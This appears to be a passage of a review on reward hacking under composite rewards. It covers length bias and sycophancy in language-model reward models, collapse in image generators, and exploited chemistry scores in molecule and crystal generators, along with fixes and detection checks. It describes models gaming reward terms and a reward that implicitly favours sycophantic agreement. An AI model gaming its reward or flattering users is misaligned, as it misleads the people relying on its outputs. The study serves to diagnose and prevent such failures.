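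Kim and Seo then introduced features one at a time to see which would keep the held-out score rising, multiplying them together instead of adding them. They first multiplied length by the share of three-word sequences in the answer that were unique. An answer of 150 words with no repetition earns 1.5. Writing it twice doubles the length but halves the unique share, so the reward stays at about 1.5. The next feature was relevance, measured by the similarity between numerical representations of the question and the answer. In the final version, answers were rewarded for length only if the question was open-ended. If the question had a definite answer, they were rewarded for similarity to a reference answer.

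| Reward | Rank correlation with held-out score | Tokens per answer | Relevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 76.5% |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 285 | 81.6% |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 84.8% |
| Different rewards by question type | 0.99 | 243 | 85.1% |

The correlation is between the trained reward and the held-out reward over the course of training. Before tuning, the model wrote 126 tokens and 85.9% of its sentences were relevant. These results come from one dataset. Another dataset showed the same trend, with correlations rising from −0.58 for length alone to 0.97 for the final version.

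Length bias has since appeared in newer kinds of reward. Wang and colleagues describe work showing that process reward models, which score each step of a solution, give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. They also report that models rewarded for accurate and consistent reasoning may produce repetitive thoughts or pointless self-corrections. But the bias is not inevitable. Han and colleagues at Meta checked beforehand that their approval score had little correlation with length, and average length changed by no more than 2% in either version trained with that score.

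Penalising length can make replies too short. Li and colleagues' brevity term left models giving nine-token guesses. Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to their learned rewards, and training failed to converge in two of the three settings. On dialogue, the penalty shortened replies from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated annotators preferred them to the unpenalised model's replies only 44% of the time. The penalty evidently removed something the annotators valued along with the padding.

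### Hidden weights in a learned reward

A learned reward model produces a single number, but that number is itself a composite. Developers usually start from a language model, which represents an answer internally as a long list of numbers called features. They add a final layer that multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. They then fit the network to pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b:

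P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Any feature that distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones in the data can acquire a weight. Nobody chooses the weights, and the features carry no labels such as "accuracy" or "length".

Answer length shows how this happens. In the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. A reward model based only on which answer was longer would best fit these figures by scoring the longer one a modest 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54 higher (the log odds). But the actual reward models depended heavily on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, length and reward had an average correlation of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

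The reward models seem to favor longer answers because length is easy to learn, which is also why the generators favored easy terms. On most training pairs, the reward models hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was better in most of the pairs the models learned with confidence, and worse in most of the pairs they confidently got wrong.

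Hidden weights make a composite reward hard to rebalance. When developers raise the stated weight of a helpfulness score, they also raise the reward for everything that contributes to the score, including length and agreement. An extra term can offset a hidden weight only if that weight is the same for every type of request. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points per 100 tokens on requests for advice and 0.1 on factual questions. A penalty of 0.2 per 100 tokens leaves +0.1 for advice and −0.1 for factual questions, so the tuned model still gains reward by padding its advice and now also gains reward by cutting factual answers short.

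Changing the data is another option, but the results are uneven. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On general questions this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model then predicted preferences only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On dialogue the correlation stayed at 0.62. Balancing succeeded on technical answers, where the tuned model wrote 148 tokens instead of 257 and annotators preferred its answers 57% of the time.

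A reward model can also give too little weight to a skill that developers want to keep. When Kim and Seo trained directly on their strong 34-billion-parameter reward model, the tuned model's win rate on a benchmark of general instructions rose from 23.2% to 44.0%, but its score on a separate collection of language tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3. When they instead used a reward with different rules for different question types, the win rate rose less, to 37.2%, but the task score stayed at 34.9.

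### Giving length its own output

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate a hidden term from the rest of the reward. Their reward model has two final layers, or heads, that share the same features. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L, and their sum has to predict people's preferences. During fitting, an additional loss pushes the heads apart:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

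Here ρ is the correlation over a batch of answers. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the length head's score correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's score is uncorrelated with length. Another loss keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they use different combinations of features. After training the reward model, developers discard the length head and tune the generator on the quality head's score alone.

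The researchers fitted ODIN to 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and it predicted 69.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. They then tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with many settings and used GPT-4 to compare the best results at each answer length. ODIN beat the ordinary reward at every length from 210 tokens upwards, even when the ordinary reward was combined with a length penalty and a cap on extreme rewards. Eight college students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's, by a margin that grew with length.

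The separation is less complete than the near-zero correlation suggests. When people preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model identified it 39.3% of the time and *ODIN* 45.4%, both below chance. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the ordinary model chose the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and *ODIN* in about 73%, so both favoured length more than people did. A likely explanation is that the correlation pools answers to different prompts, which can hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

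The method also needs a feature that developers can measure, and no program can count sycophancy as it counts tokens. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) instead uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates how sycophantic an answer is from a network's internal activity. The reward then includes a penalty based on that estimate. The researchers measured how much more positive a model's feedback on a text was when the user claimed to like the text than when the user claimed to dislike it. Stronger optimisation of the original reward widened this gap, which suggests that the reward implicitly favoured agreement. Optimising the reward with the penalty made the model less sycophantic.

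## What does the failure look like in image generators?

When one score dominates, an image generator can drop the subject of the prompt or make nearly the same picture for every prompt. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, often over 50 steps, until a picture is left. Developers can score only the finished picture, so a single score has to guide changes at many steps. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem.

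*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the tuning methods into two main groups, each with a well-known example from 2023. Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) treats every denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. It needs only the score. Direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT) instead passes the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps. Later reinforcement learning methods such as Flow-GRPO compare pictures made from the same prompt, as GRPO does with text.

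Developers choose mainly among five kinds of reward term:

| Term | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | How attractive the picture is | LAION aesthetic score |
| Text–image similarity | How well the picture matches the prompt | CLIP |
| Human-preference score | Which picture people would prefer for the prompt | HPS, PickScore, ImageReward |
| Object check | Whether the requested objects are there, in the right number and place | GenEval, Grounding DINO |
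| Text-rendering check | Whether the lettering in the picture matches the requested words | Text-recognition (OCR) software |

These terms are less independent than they look because several are built on CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in a common numerical form. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the LAION predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's features, and that HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fitted to human preferences. A sum of several such terms may therefore miss the same flaws as one of them.

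### Semantic collapse and diversity collapse

Kang and colleagues name two typical failures: semantic collapse, in which the content of the prompt disappears from the picture, and diversity collapse, in which the pictures become more and more alike. Both were already known from the original DDPO and DRaFT papers. When Kang and colleagues used DRaFT to maximise the LAION aesthetic score, the subjects gradually dissolved into abstract textures, and pictures made from different prompts had very similar backgrounds.

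A reward that gives the prompt zero weight can be expected to cause semantic collapse. Diversity collapse also occurs because the score rates one picture at a time, so it cannot reward variety across a set. The average score is highest when every picture resembles the best one.

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues limited the number of queries each method could make to the aesthetic predictor. They measured semantic collapse with ImageReward, which scores how well a picture suits its prompt, and diversity collapse with DreamSim, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

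| Method | Aesthetic score | Fit to the prompt | Difference between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the score itself | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, which follows the gradient of a learned estimate | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF, their own method | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

All three methods included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone did not prevent either failure. SEIKO and SQDF reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SEIKO's pictures had largely lost their subjects and were less than half as varied as SQDF's. A model can evidently reach a high aesthetic score without losing the picture's content, so SEIKO's collapse resulted from how its training reached that score rather than from an unavoidable trade-off.

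SQDF differs from the other methods in several ways, including by reducing the reward's influence on the early denoising steps. Without this reduction, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but diversity and fit to the prompt dropped significantly.

Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis that methods using the reward's gradient are more prone to reward hacking, because they have direct access to whatever raises the score. Kang and colleagues' results support this only in part. DRaFT and ReFL, a similar gradient method, reached high aesthetic scores while fit and diversity fell sharply. But DDPO, which uses no reward gradient, also lost diversity quickly and never reached a comparable aesthetic score.

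### What each reward improves and damages

Hong and colleagues compared several rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro, in versions with one and seven billion parameters. Janus-Pro builds a picture token by token instead of removing noise, so the failures are not peculiar to diffusion. The researchers trained for about 3,000 steps on each of these rewards:

- HPS, the human-preference score
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
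- ORM, a language model fitted to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and consistency with the prompt. In the smaller model, the measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the trained score but lowered human preference, aesthetic quality and a separate measure of image quality. Three other measures, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier, moderate improvements.

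Optimising for HPS produced oversaturated colours, which remained when the researchers added Grounding DINO. Optimising for the two rewards for matching the prompt produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects.

Under all four rewards, the pictures also contained structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had artefacts and one that did not. HPS scored the artefact-free picture higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. Grounding DINO scored both pictures the same in 143 pairs. None of these terms reliably penalised artefacts, so no weighting of them could have done so either.

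The researchers therefore built a new term, ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and use the probability of "no" as the score:

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The wording of the question was refined automatically using about 200 example pictures. The resulting score favoured the sound picture in 161 of the 202 pairs.

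To test the trained generators, they used WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. These are the results for the larger model:

| Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
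| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| All three: HPS, Grounding DINO, ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Tuning with HPS alone is a clear case of over-weighting, because it made the pictures more attractive but less realistic and less faithful than the untuned model's. Adding Grounding DINO raised both realism and faithfulness above the untuned model's levels. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism by 0.186 but removed most of the gain in aesthetic quality.

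Hong and colleagues tested the artefact term with five rewards, including a four-part combination from an earlier project, on both model sizes. The term raised realism in all ten comparisons and consistency in nine, but lowered aesthetic quality in seven. They consider the aesthetic loss an expected result of less exaggerated colour.

The damage looks milder in the smaller model. Every reward, including HPS alone, improved all three WISE measures over the untuned version, although the artefacts still appeared. The untuned version scored only 0.242 for consistency and 0.355 for realism, so it started far from the trade-off curve.

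Whether training on HPS made the larger model worse also depends on how the measures are weighted. WISE uses weights of 0.7 for consistency, 0.2 for realism and 0.1 for aesthetic quality. With these weights, the training lowered the model's score from 0.469 to 0.451. With equal weights, the average would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515.

### Pictures without backgrounds

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that rewards a program can check typically cause worse failures than rewards learned from human preferences. The preference rewards led their diffusion models to repeat certain styles and colours. When they trained only on GenEval, one such check, the requested objects were often correct, but the backgrounds became simpler or disappeared, sometimes very early in training. GenEval gives no credit for a background, and a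 plain one probably makes the objects easier to detect.

A text-rendering check verifies only that the words in the picture are the requested ones, so an image could get the maximum score even if oversized, plain lettering crowds out the rest of the scene.

Liang and colleagues then added HPS to GenEval as a second reward. In their sample pictures, the objects remained and the scenes became richer and more natural. This reduced and delayed the failure, but with enough further training the model could still come to rely on shortcuts, so the researchers recommend stopping early. A KL penalty slowed training but didn't change the kind of failure that appeared at a given reward.

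Adding HPS and CLIP to a GenEval reward lowered the GenEval score. The table shows GenEval scores for two versions of Stable Diffusion after 300 training iterations, first with GenEval alone as the reward and then with all three terms weighted equally.

| Model and training method | Untuned | GenEval alone | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liang and colleagues' method | 0.156 | 0.639 | 0.499 |
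| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Liang and colleagues' method | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO | 0.201 | 0.962 | 0.771 |

With the same equal weights, the newer model lost 0.05 points under one training method and 0.19 under the other. Liang and colleagues' method also trains a network to predict the reward from half-finished pictures. Predicting each reward separately improved all three scores compared with a single shared prediction. The researchers attribute this partly to the rewards' different scales.

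### Does every prompt have its own ceiling?

Adding reward terms does not cure the failure. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that this is because each prompt has its own upper limit on the reward that good pictures can earn. Suppose good pictures of a foggy street score at most 0.6 and good pictures of a carnival at most 0.9. If training pushes a generator towards 0.9 on both prompts, it can reach that score for the street only by spoiling the picture, for instance with garish colours.

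Formally, they take the set of acceptable pictures for a prompt and define the upper limit of each reward as the highest score in that set. A picture counts as reward-hacked if it exceeds the limit on at least one reward and people would judge it worse than every acceptable picture. According to the paper, existing methods cause such hacking because they minimise

L(x) = C − Σ_k w_k·R_k(x)

where x is a picture, the sum is its composite reward, and C is one target for all prompts. If C is above the limit for some prompt, training keeps pushing that prompt's pictures past it.

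This argument is weaker than it looks. C is a constant, so changing it has no effect on the gradient, and training would push just as hard with a lower C. The real problem is that the loss keeps falling as the reward rises, with no point at which training should stop. The claim that pictures beyond the limit are bad is also close to true by definition, since no acceptable picture can score higher than the best-scoring acceptable picture. The useful part of the idea is to give each prompt a target that training can actually reach. Ba and colleagues do this in four steps:

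1. Before training, they generate 50 pictures for each prompt and score them on four rewards. They keep only the pictures on that prompt's trade-off curve.
2. During training, they compare new pictures with that curve. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another, matches the scores of inferior pictures to points on the curve. The remaining distance is the loss.
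3. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o looks for early signs of collapse. Each reward has its own signs, such as blurred texture for CLIP, or oversaturation and vertical stripes for HPS. If GPT-4o finds any, the system drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model.
4. Once the remaining rewards are stable, better pictures from the current batch replace the fixed curve as targets.

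The four rewards were CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP. ICT measures how fully a picture contains the content of the text, and HP measures human preference. Both are newer scores from earlier work by several of the same researchers. In tests, ICT and HP predicted which picture people preferred about 88% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. The system dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that less accurate rewards collapse first.

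The table compares pictures from each version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo tuned with the method against the untuned model's pictures. It gives the percentage of pictures that scored higher on each reward, then the percentages that scored better or worse on all four.

| Tuning | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Better on all | Worse on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
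| Weighted sum of all four | 50.8 | 56.4 | 46.5 | 86.0 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Ba and colleagues' method | 56.4 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

The weighted sum shown, with weights of 2, 3, 2 and 3 in column order, was the best of the four tested by the last two measures. HPS dominated it, although HP had the same weight. The new method did better on both joint measures, but only about one picture in six improved on every reward, and most pictures did not improve on CLIP.

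Ba and colleagues also report that 48.0% of their pictures improved on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% for the model tuned on HP alone. The 36.2% conflicts with the figures in the table. If 52.5% of that model's pictures improved on ICT and 90.3% on HP, at least 42.8% must have improved on both. The advantage is therefore probably closer to 5 percentage points than to 12.

The researchers' tests of the separate steps cast further doubt on the theory of upper limits. When they used prompt-specific targets but kept all four rewards, only 7.4% of pictures improved on every reward and 7.2% got worse on every one. The plain weighted sum did better on both counts, although the researchers measured it at its best point in training. Dropping the collapsing rewards raised the first figure to 14.9% and lowered the second to 4.3%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing unreliable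 rewards rather than from respecting each prompt's limit.

The best evidence for the complete method is a human evaluation in which ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts on fidelity and visual appeal. They preferred the new method's pictures to the untuned model's 76% of the time, to the weighted sum's 80% of the time, and to those of the model tuned on HP alone 61% of the time. But the method may not work for text, because Li and colleagues found that a version adapted for language models collapsed.

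## What does the failure look like in generated molecules and crystals?

Researchers who generate molecules and crystals usually want structures that nobody has made, so they have to score most candidates with a formula instead of a laboratory test. One long-standing composite reward for molecules is penalised logP:

penalised logP = logP − difficulty of synthesis − ring penalty

The first term, logP, measures how much better a compound dissolves in oil than in water. It is the base-10 logarithm of the compound's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, divided by its concentration in water, so a logP of 3 means the concentration in octanol is a thousand times that in water. A drug has to be oily enough to cross cell membranes, but not so oily that it hardly dissolves in blood. The difficulty score estimates from a molecule's structure how hard it would be to make, from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard).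 The ring penalty applies to rings of more than six atoms.

Standard software predicts logP by adding up a contribution from each atom, so the prediction can keep rising as the molecule grows. Suppose that each carbon added to a chain, together with its hydrogens, contributes 0.4. A plain chain is simple, so the difficulty score changes little, and it has no rings to penalise. Even if the longer chain raised the difficulty score all the way from 1 to 10, 23 added carbons would offset the 9-point penalty, and every further carbon would increase the total reward.

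The score also rewards something that chemists don't want, because a useful drug needs a moderate logP and not the highest possible one.

### Iodine, sulfur and greasy chains

In *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation*, You, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a network called GCPN to build molecules step by step, up to a limit of 38 atoms. Their reward added several terms to a chemical score, each with a fixed range. The chemical score ranged from −4 to 4, and a filter for strained shapes and reactive groups added between −2 and 2. A second network, which scored a molecule's resemblance to known ones, added between −1 and 1 during construction and again at the end. They also kept training GCPN to imitate molecules from ZINC, a database of commercially available compounds.

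Most of the molecules looked realistic. In very rare cases, mainly when the researchers reduced the resemblance reward and the imitation training, GCPN produced unrealistic molecules with extremely high scores. One of these got its high score from iodine, which contributes more to predicted logP per atom than any other element in the model. Reducing the realism terms increases the relative weight of logP, so this is over-weighting. The logP term is also flawed, because its formula is unreliable for molecules very different from those used to fit it.

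GCPN's results also show that a term's upper limit matters. When the researchers optimised QED, a drug-likeness score that runs from 0 to 1, the best generated molecule scored 0.948, the same as the best molecule in ZINC. When they optimised penalised logP, the best generated molecule scored 7.98, while the best in ZINC scored 4.52. They had mapped the range of scores in ZINC roughly onto the reward's range and cut off anything beyond it. This should have removed the incentive to go much higher, so the cut-off may have been looser than this description suggests.

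In another experiment, GCPN received a reward for bringing logP close to the middle of a target range, so making a molecule ever oilier no longer increased the reward. For a target of 5 to 5.5, 54.7% of the generated molecules fell within the range, compared with 1.3% of molecules in ZINC.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration*, pushed penalised logP much further. In their method, GEGL, a neural network proposes molecules, a genetic algorithm mutates and recombines the best of them, and the network learns to imitate the top scorers. They limited molecules to 81 characters in a standard text notation. GEGL averaged 31.40 over five runs, with no variation to two decimal places, which suggests that every run reached the highest-scoring structure that fits within the limit. It produced long chains of sulfur atoms, which the researchers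 called unrealistic.

Ahn and colleagues point out that three earlier projects had reported similar sulfur chains. One used reinforcement learning, one searched a network's internal representation of molecules, and one used a genetic algorithm. The exploit therefore seems to come from the score rather than from any one way of optimising it. This also casts doubt on the score as a measure of progress. The published results they list rise from 2.87 to 27.22 before GEGL, but some of that rise may reflect looser size limits and more thorough exploitation.

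In *TRACE*, Muthyala, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use penalised logP only as a diagnostic. They compared their search method, TRACE, with the existing method LOL-BO, allowing each 1,000 evaluations and at most 60 non-hydrogen atoms per molecule. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Best score | Atoms in the best molecule | Rank correlation between size and score |
|---|---|---|---|
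| LOL-BO | 18.23 | 59.2 | 0.63 |
| TRACE | 14.84 | 59.8 | 0.84 |

Both methods produced molecules that were almost at the size limit. LOL-BO's best molecules contained long water-repelling chains and, in some runs, unusual phosphorus-rich groups. The researchers did not take its higher score as evidence of better molecular design. On six other design tasks, LOL-BO had the worst average rank of the seven methods they tested, and TRACE had the best. The researchers used a simplified version of LOL-BO, with part of its network frozen, so the comparison is better evidence about the score than about the original method.

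### Repairing penalised logP one term at a time

Putting the terms on a common scale doesn't always prevent these exploits. Kraev (2018), in *Grammars and reinforcement learning for molecule optimization*, did this and still got absurd molecules. Following earlier work, Kraev subtracted each term's average over ZINC and divided by its standard deviation before adding the terms. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, generated molecules as sequences of grammar rules, and training reinforced only the highest-scoring molecule in each batch of 40.

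Without further restrictions, the best molecule scored 46.45. It had 13 aromatic rings (flat, stable rings like benzene), whereas molecules in ZINC average 1.85. The optimiser added rings to raise logP, which made the difficulty score much worse. It then attached many halogen atoms, which lowered the score to 1.00, the easiest rating on the scale.

No molecule can score better on the difficulty term than this one, so giving that term more weight could not have made it less attractive relative to others. After normalisation, the term contributed 2.46 points. The other 43.99 came almost entirely from logP, since avoiding large rings adds very little to the score. Normalising by the spread in ZINC balances the terms for ordinary molecules, but does not limit how far an optimiser can move one term beyond that spread.

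Kraev therefore added two penalties. With S for the normalised ease of synthesis, C for the normalised ring term and a for the number of aromatic rings, the new reward was

R = logP + S + C + 20·min(S, 0) − 5·max(a − 5, 0)

The first penalty applies when a molecule is harder to make than average, and the second applies to each aromatic ring after the fifth. (The published formula has "min" in the last term, which would instead reward molecules for having fewer than five rings, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) To keep the network close to a version trained only to imitate ZINC, Kraev also penalized the squared distance between the two versions' parameters. The table shows the best molecule under each setting, scored without the added penalties.

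| Setting | Score | Normalised ease of synthesis | Aromatic rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor, no added penalties | 46.45 | 2.46 | 13 |
| Weak anchor, difficulty penalty | 12.25 | 0.08 | 12 |
| Weak anchor, both penalties | 9.48 | 0.27 | 7 |
| Strong anchor, difficulty penalty | 5.68 | 1.31 | 5 |

The difficulty penalty would not have applied to the first molecule, whose ease of synthesis was well above average. The anchor therefore probably caused much of the fall from 46.45 to 12.25, although the penalty may have blocked the hard-to-make intermediate molecules that led to the first one. The ring penalty reduced the number of rings, but the molecules still had far more halogens than usual.

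Doubling the strength of the anchor helped more than the ring penalty. Kraev judged the resulting molecules much more similar to those in ZINC, with a greater variety of rings and just one chlorine atom. Their scores were also the lowest in the table, so a high score on this reward was a sign of failure. Even with the stronger anchor, the top molecule had five aromatic rings, about three standard deviations above the ZINC average.

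### Drug-design scores with an upper limit

Rewards for drug design usually combine more relevant terms, such as similarity to a known drug, predicted activity and several desired properties. Ahn and colleagues also tested GEGL on GuacaMol, a benchmark of 20 such tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. GEGL scored perfectly on 13. These scores cannot grow with the size of the molecule, but a molecule that chemists would reject can still score highly.

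To check for this, they applied an expert-designed filter for reactive or otherwise undesirable structures, but only after the search, so GEGL could not exploit it. The scores stayed the same on 14 tasks and fell on six, lowering the average from 0.92 to 0.88. The largest fall was from 1.000 to 0.552. A lower score does not necessarily mean that the optimiser exploited the reward, because a filter can also reject a legitimate target.

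In one task, a molecule that passed the filter and one that failed it both scored 0.756. The rejected molecule contained an enol, a chemical group that is often reactive. None of the reward's terms accounted for this. The researchers show examples from three other tasks, and in two of them the rejected molecule scored slightly higher than the accepted one.

The damage here is modest compared with penalised logP. On most tasks, GEGL found acceptable molecules that scored as well as the best ones overall, so a simple filter was enough to remove the bad ones. With penalised logP, the unrealistic molecules score far above any realistic one, so filtering them out would remove most of the apparent gain.

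### A crystal generator that repacked known elements

Crystal generators have a similar problem with stability. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to tune OMatG, a model that generates a crystal's elements, atom positions and the repeating cell that contains them. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, describes a series of rewards that the model exploited and the changes they made in response.

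A crystal is stable if no combination of other materials with the same overall composition has lower energy. Researchers measure stability by the energy above the hull, which is the difference between the crystal's energy and the lowest energy that known materials can reach at that composition. Prakash and colleagues used a benchmark that classifies a crystal as metastable if it is at most 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom above the hull. A metastable crystal may persist even if it isn't the most stable form. During training, they estimated energies with UMA, a machine-learned model.

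Five rewards failed before they arrived at the final one:

| What the reward favoured | What the generator produced | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms that move little when the structure settles | Nearly motionless structures with implausible energies | Rewarded low energy instead |
| Strong binding between the atoms | Fluorides that bind strongly but are far less stable than their competitors | Measured energy above the hull |
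| Energy as far below the hull as possible | Lithium–oxygen compounds with spuriously low energies | Gave no extra reward below the hull |
| Energy close to the hull, plus a leftover geometry term | Oxygen and fluorine compounds with few known competitors | Withheld the reward where competitors were too few |
| The full reward, with doubtful cases left out of training | New arrangements of single elements | Gave single-element crystals the minimum reward |

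The second failure shows that strong binding can be a misleading sign of stability. The share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and binding became very strong, but the typical structure was 1.08 eV per atom above the convex hull, more than ten times the limit for metastability.

In the third and fourth cases, the generator moved to compositions with few known competing materials. A crystal can easily be near the hull there because there is little to compare it with. Prakash and colleagues tried to prevent the fourth failure with a KL penalty on the choice of elements, but the share of structures with fluorine still rose from 12% to 60%. That share fell to 7% when they withheld the reward from crystals with fewer than 12 reference materials near the hull.

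The way they withheld it caused the fifth failure. They gave doubtful crystals an advantage of zero and left them out of the group's average. Training therefore never discouraged these crystals, but it did discourage others that scored below average, so the share of doubtful crystals rose from 19% to 58% during training. Nearly all the growth came from single elements in new arrangements, such as a different packing of magnesium atoms. These count as unique and novel because no reference structure matches them, but they are not useful discoveries.

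The final reward, written here with its constants filled in, is

r = −1 + c·(s + n + 1) + 0.4·d

Here s is minus the energy above the hull, limited to between −1 and 0. The term n, between 0 and 1, rewards novelty and uniqueness, and c, also between 0 and 1, lowers the reward when a composition repeats within a group. The last term, d, rewards a crystal for making the batch more diverse. A new, unrepeated crystal 0.05 eV above the hull earns −1 + (−0.05 + 1 + 1), or 0.95, before the diversity term. A single-element crystal gets the minimum of −1 for the main part of the reward, and so does any crystal more than 0.1 eV below the hull, since such a value probably reflects an error in UMA.

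### How much of the improvement was real?

Each model generated 2,500 structures. The table lists how many were hits, meaning that the benchmark classified them as metastable, unique and novel.

| Model | Hits | Single elements among them | Compounds among them | Hits with too few reference materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 336 (13.4%) | 7 | 329 | 21.7% |
| Tuned without the single-element rule | 939 (37.6%) | 502 | 437 | 63.4% |
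| Tuned with the final reward | 1,138 (45.5%) | 4 | 1,134 | 23.5% |

The hit rate almost tripled without the rule for single elements, but the number of compounds rose by only a third, whereas it more than tripled with the rule. Among hits with enough reference materials, the total rose from about 263 to about 871, so the improvement does not depend on the doubtful hits with too few.

The benchmark shares some components with the reward, including UMA and the emphasis on novelty. Prakash and colleagues therefore checked a sample of structures with density functional theory (DFT), a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that no reward had used. DFT and UMA agreed on whether the crystal was within the metastability limit for 63 of the 67 structures with enough reference materials. Most of these structures came from earlier versions of the model or from the model before tuning. For the final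 model, the two methods agreed on 20 of 22 structures.

One of those 20 agreements means little because the two estimates were far apart. UMA put a cobalt–holmium compound at 0.101 eV above the hull and DFT put it at 0.283 eV, both outside the limit. DFT also cannot determine stability in the cases with too few reference materials, because its hull lacks the same competing materials. About a quarter of the final model's hits are therefore candidates whose stability nobody has established.

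The improvement also came with a drop in the share of structures that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks, from 94.1% to 69.8%. The number of novel structures that were fully stable, rather than metastable, did not increase, with eight before tuning and seven after. The reward gives little incentive to make metastable structures fully stable. The final model's valid structures were on average 0.07 eV above the hull, so reaching the hull would add only 0.07 to the reward, whereas novelty and uniqueness are worth up to 1.

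Selecting for stability alone had the opposite effect. The researchers ranked 47,795 structures from the untuned model by the stability reward and kept the top 2,500. Of these, 72 were fully stable, unique and novel, but only 11.5% of the valid structures were novel, and the overall hit rate fell to 7.7%. A developer who cared only about fully stable new materials would prefer this result, even though it scores lower than the untuned model on the benchmark's main measure.

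Prakash and colleagues also swapped rewards between OMatG and Chemeleon2, another crystal generator. Their reward raised Chemeleon2's hit rate from 36.6% to 43.7%, while tuning OMatG with Chemeleon2's reward gave a hit rate of only 18.6%. Chemeleon2's reward rescales every term to between 0 and 1 within each batch, although the energy term originally varies about 60 times as much as the term for diverse compositions. After rescaling, energy supplied only about 30% of the differences the generator could learn from.

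In a closely related run, the composition-diversity score rose by 0.175 and the energy score by 0.082. The researchers offer the interpretation that rescaling gave novelty and diversity too much influence and stability too little, the reverse of the problem that a common scale normally solves. Each exchange was a single run. Chemeleon2 also did well with the same reward, perhaps because its fixed decoder already prevents many implausible structures.

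## How can a dominant term be detected?

Prakash and colleagues found each of their five faulty crystal rewards only after training a generator on it. Developers can run some checks before they combine the terms and others during joint training. Early checks can prevent a wasted training run, but they examine the terms one at a time, so they reveal little about how the terms will interact.

### Testing each term alone

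Li and colleagues test each term separately before joint training. They train a copy of the reference model on that term alone for 300 steps, measure how far the copy has drifted, and discard it. To measure drift, they have the copy answer 256 held-out prompts and calculate the per-token reverse KL, the same divergence that the KL penalty uses. A large value means the copy now writes things the reference model would hardly ever write, which suggests that the term has a shortcut.

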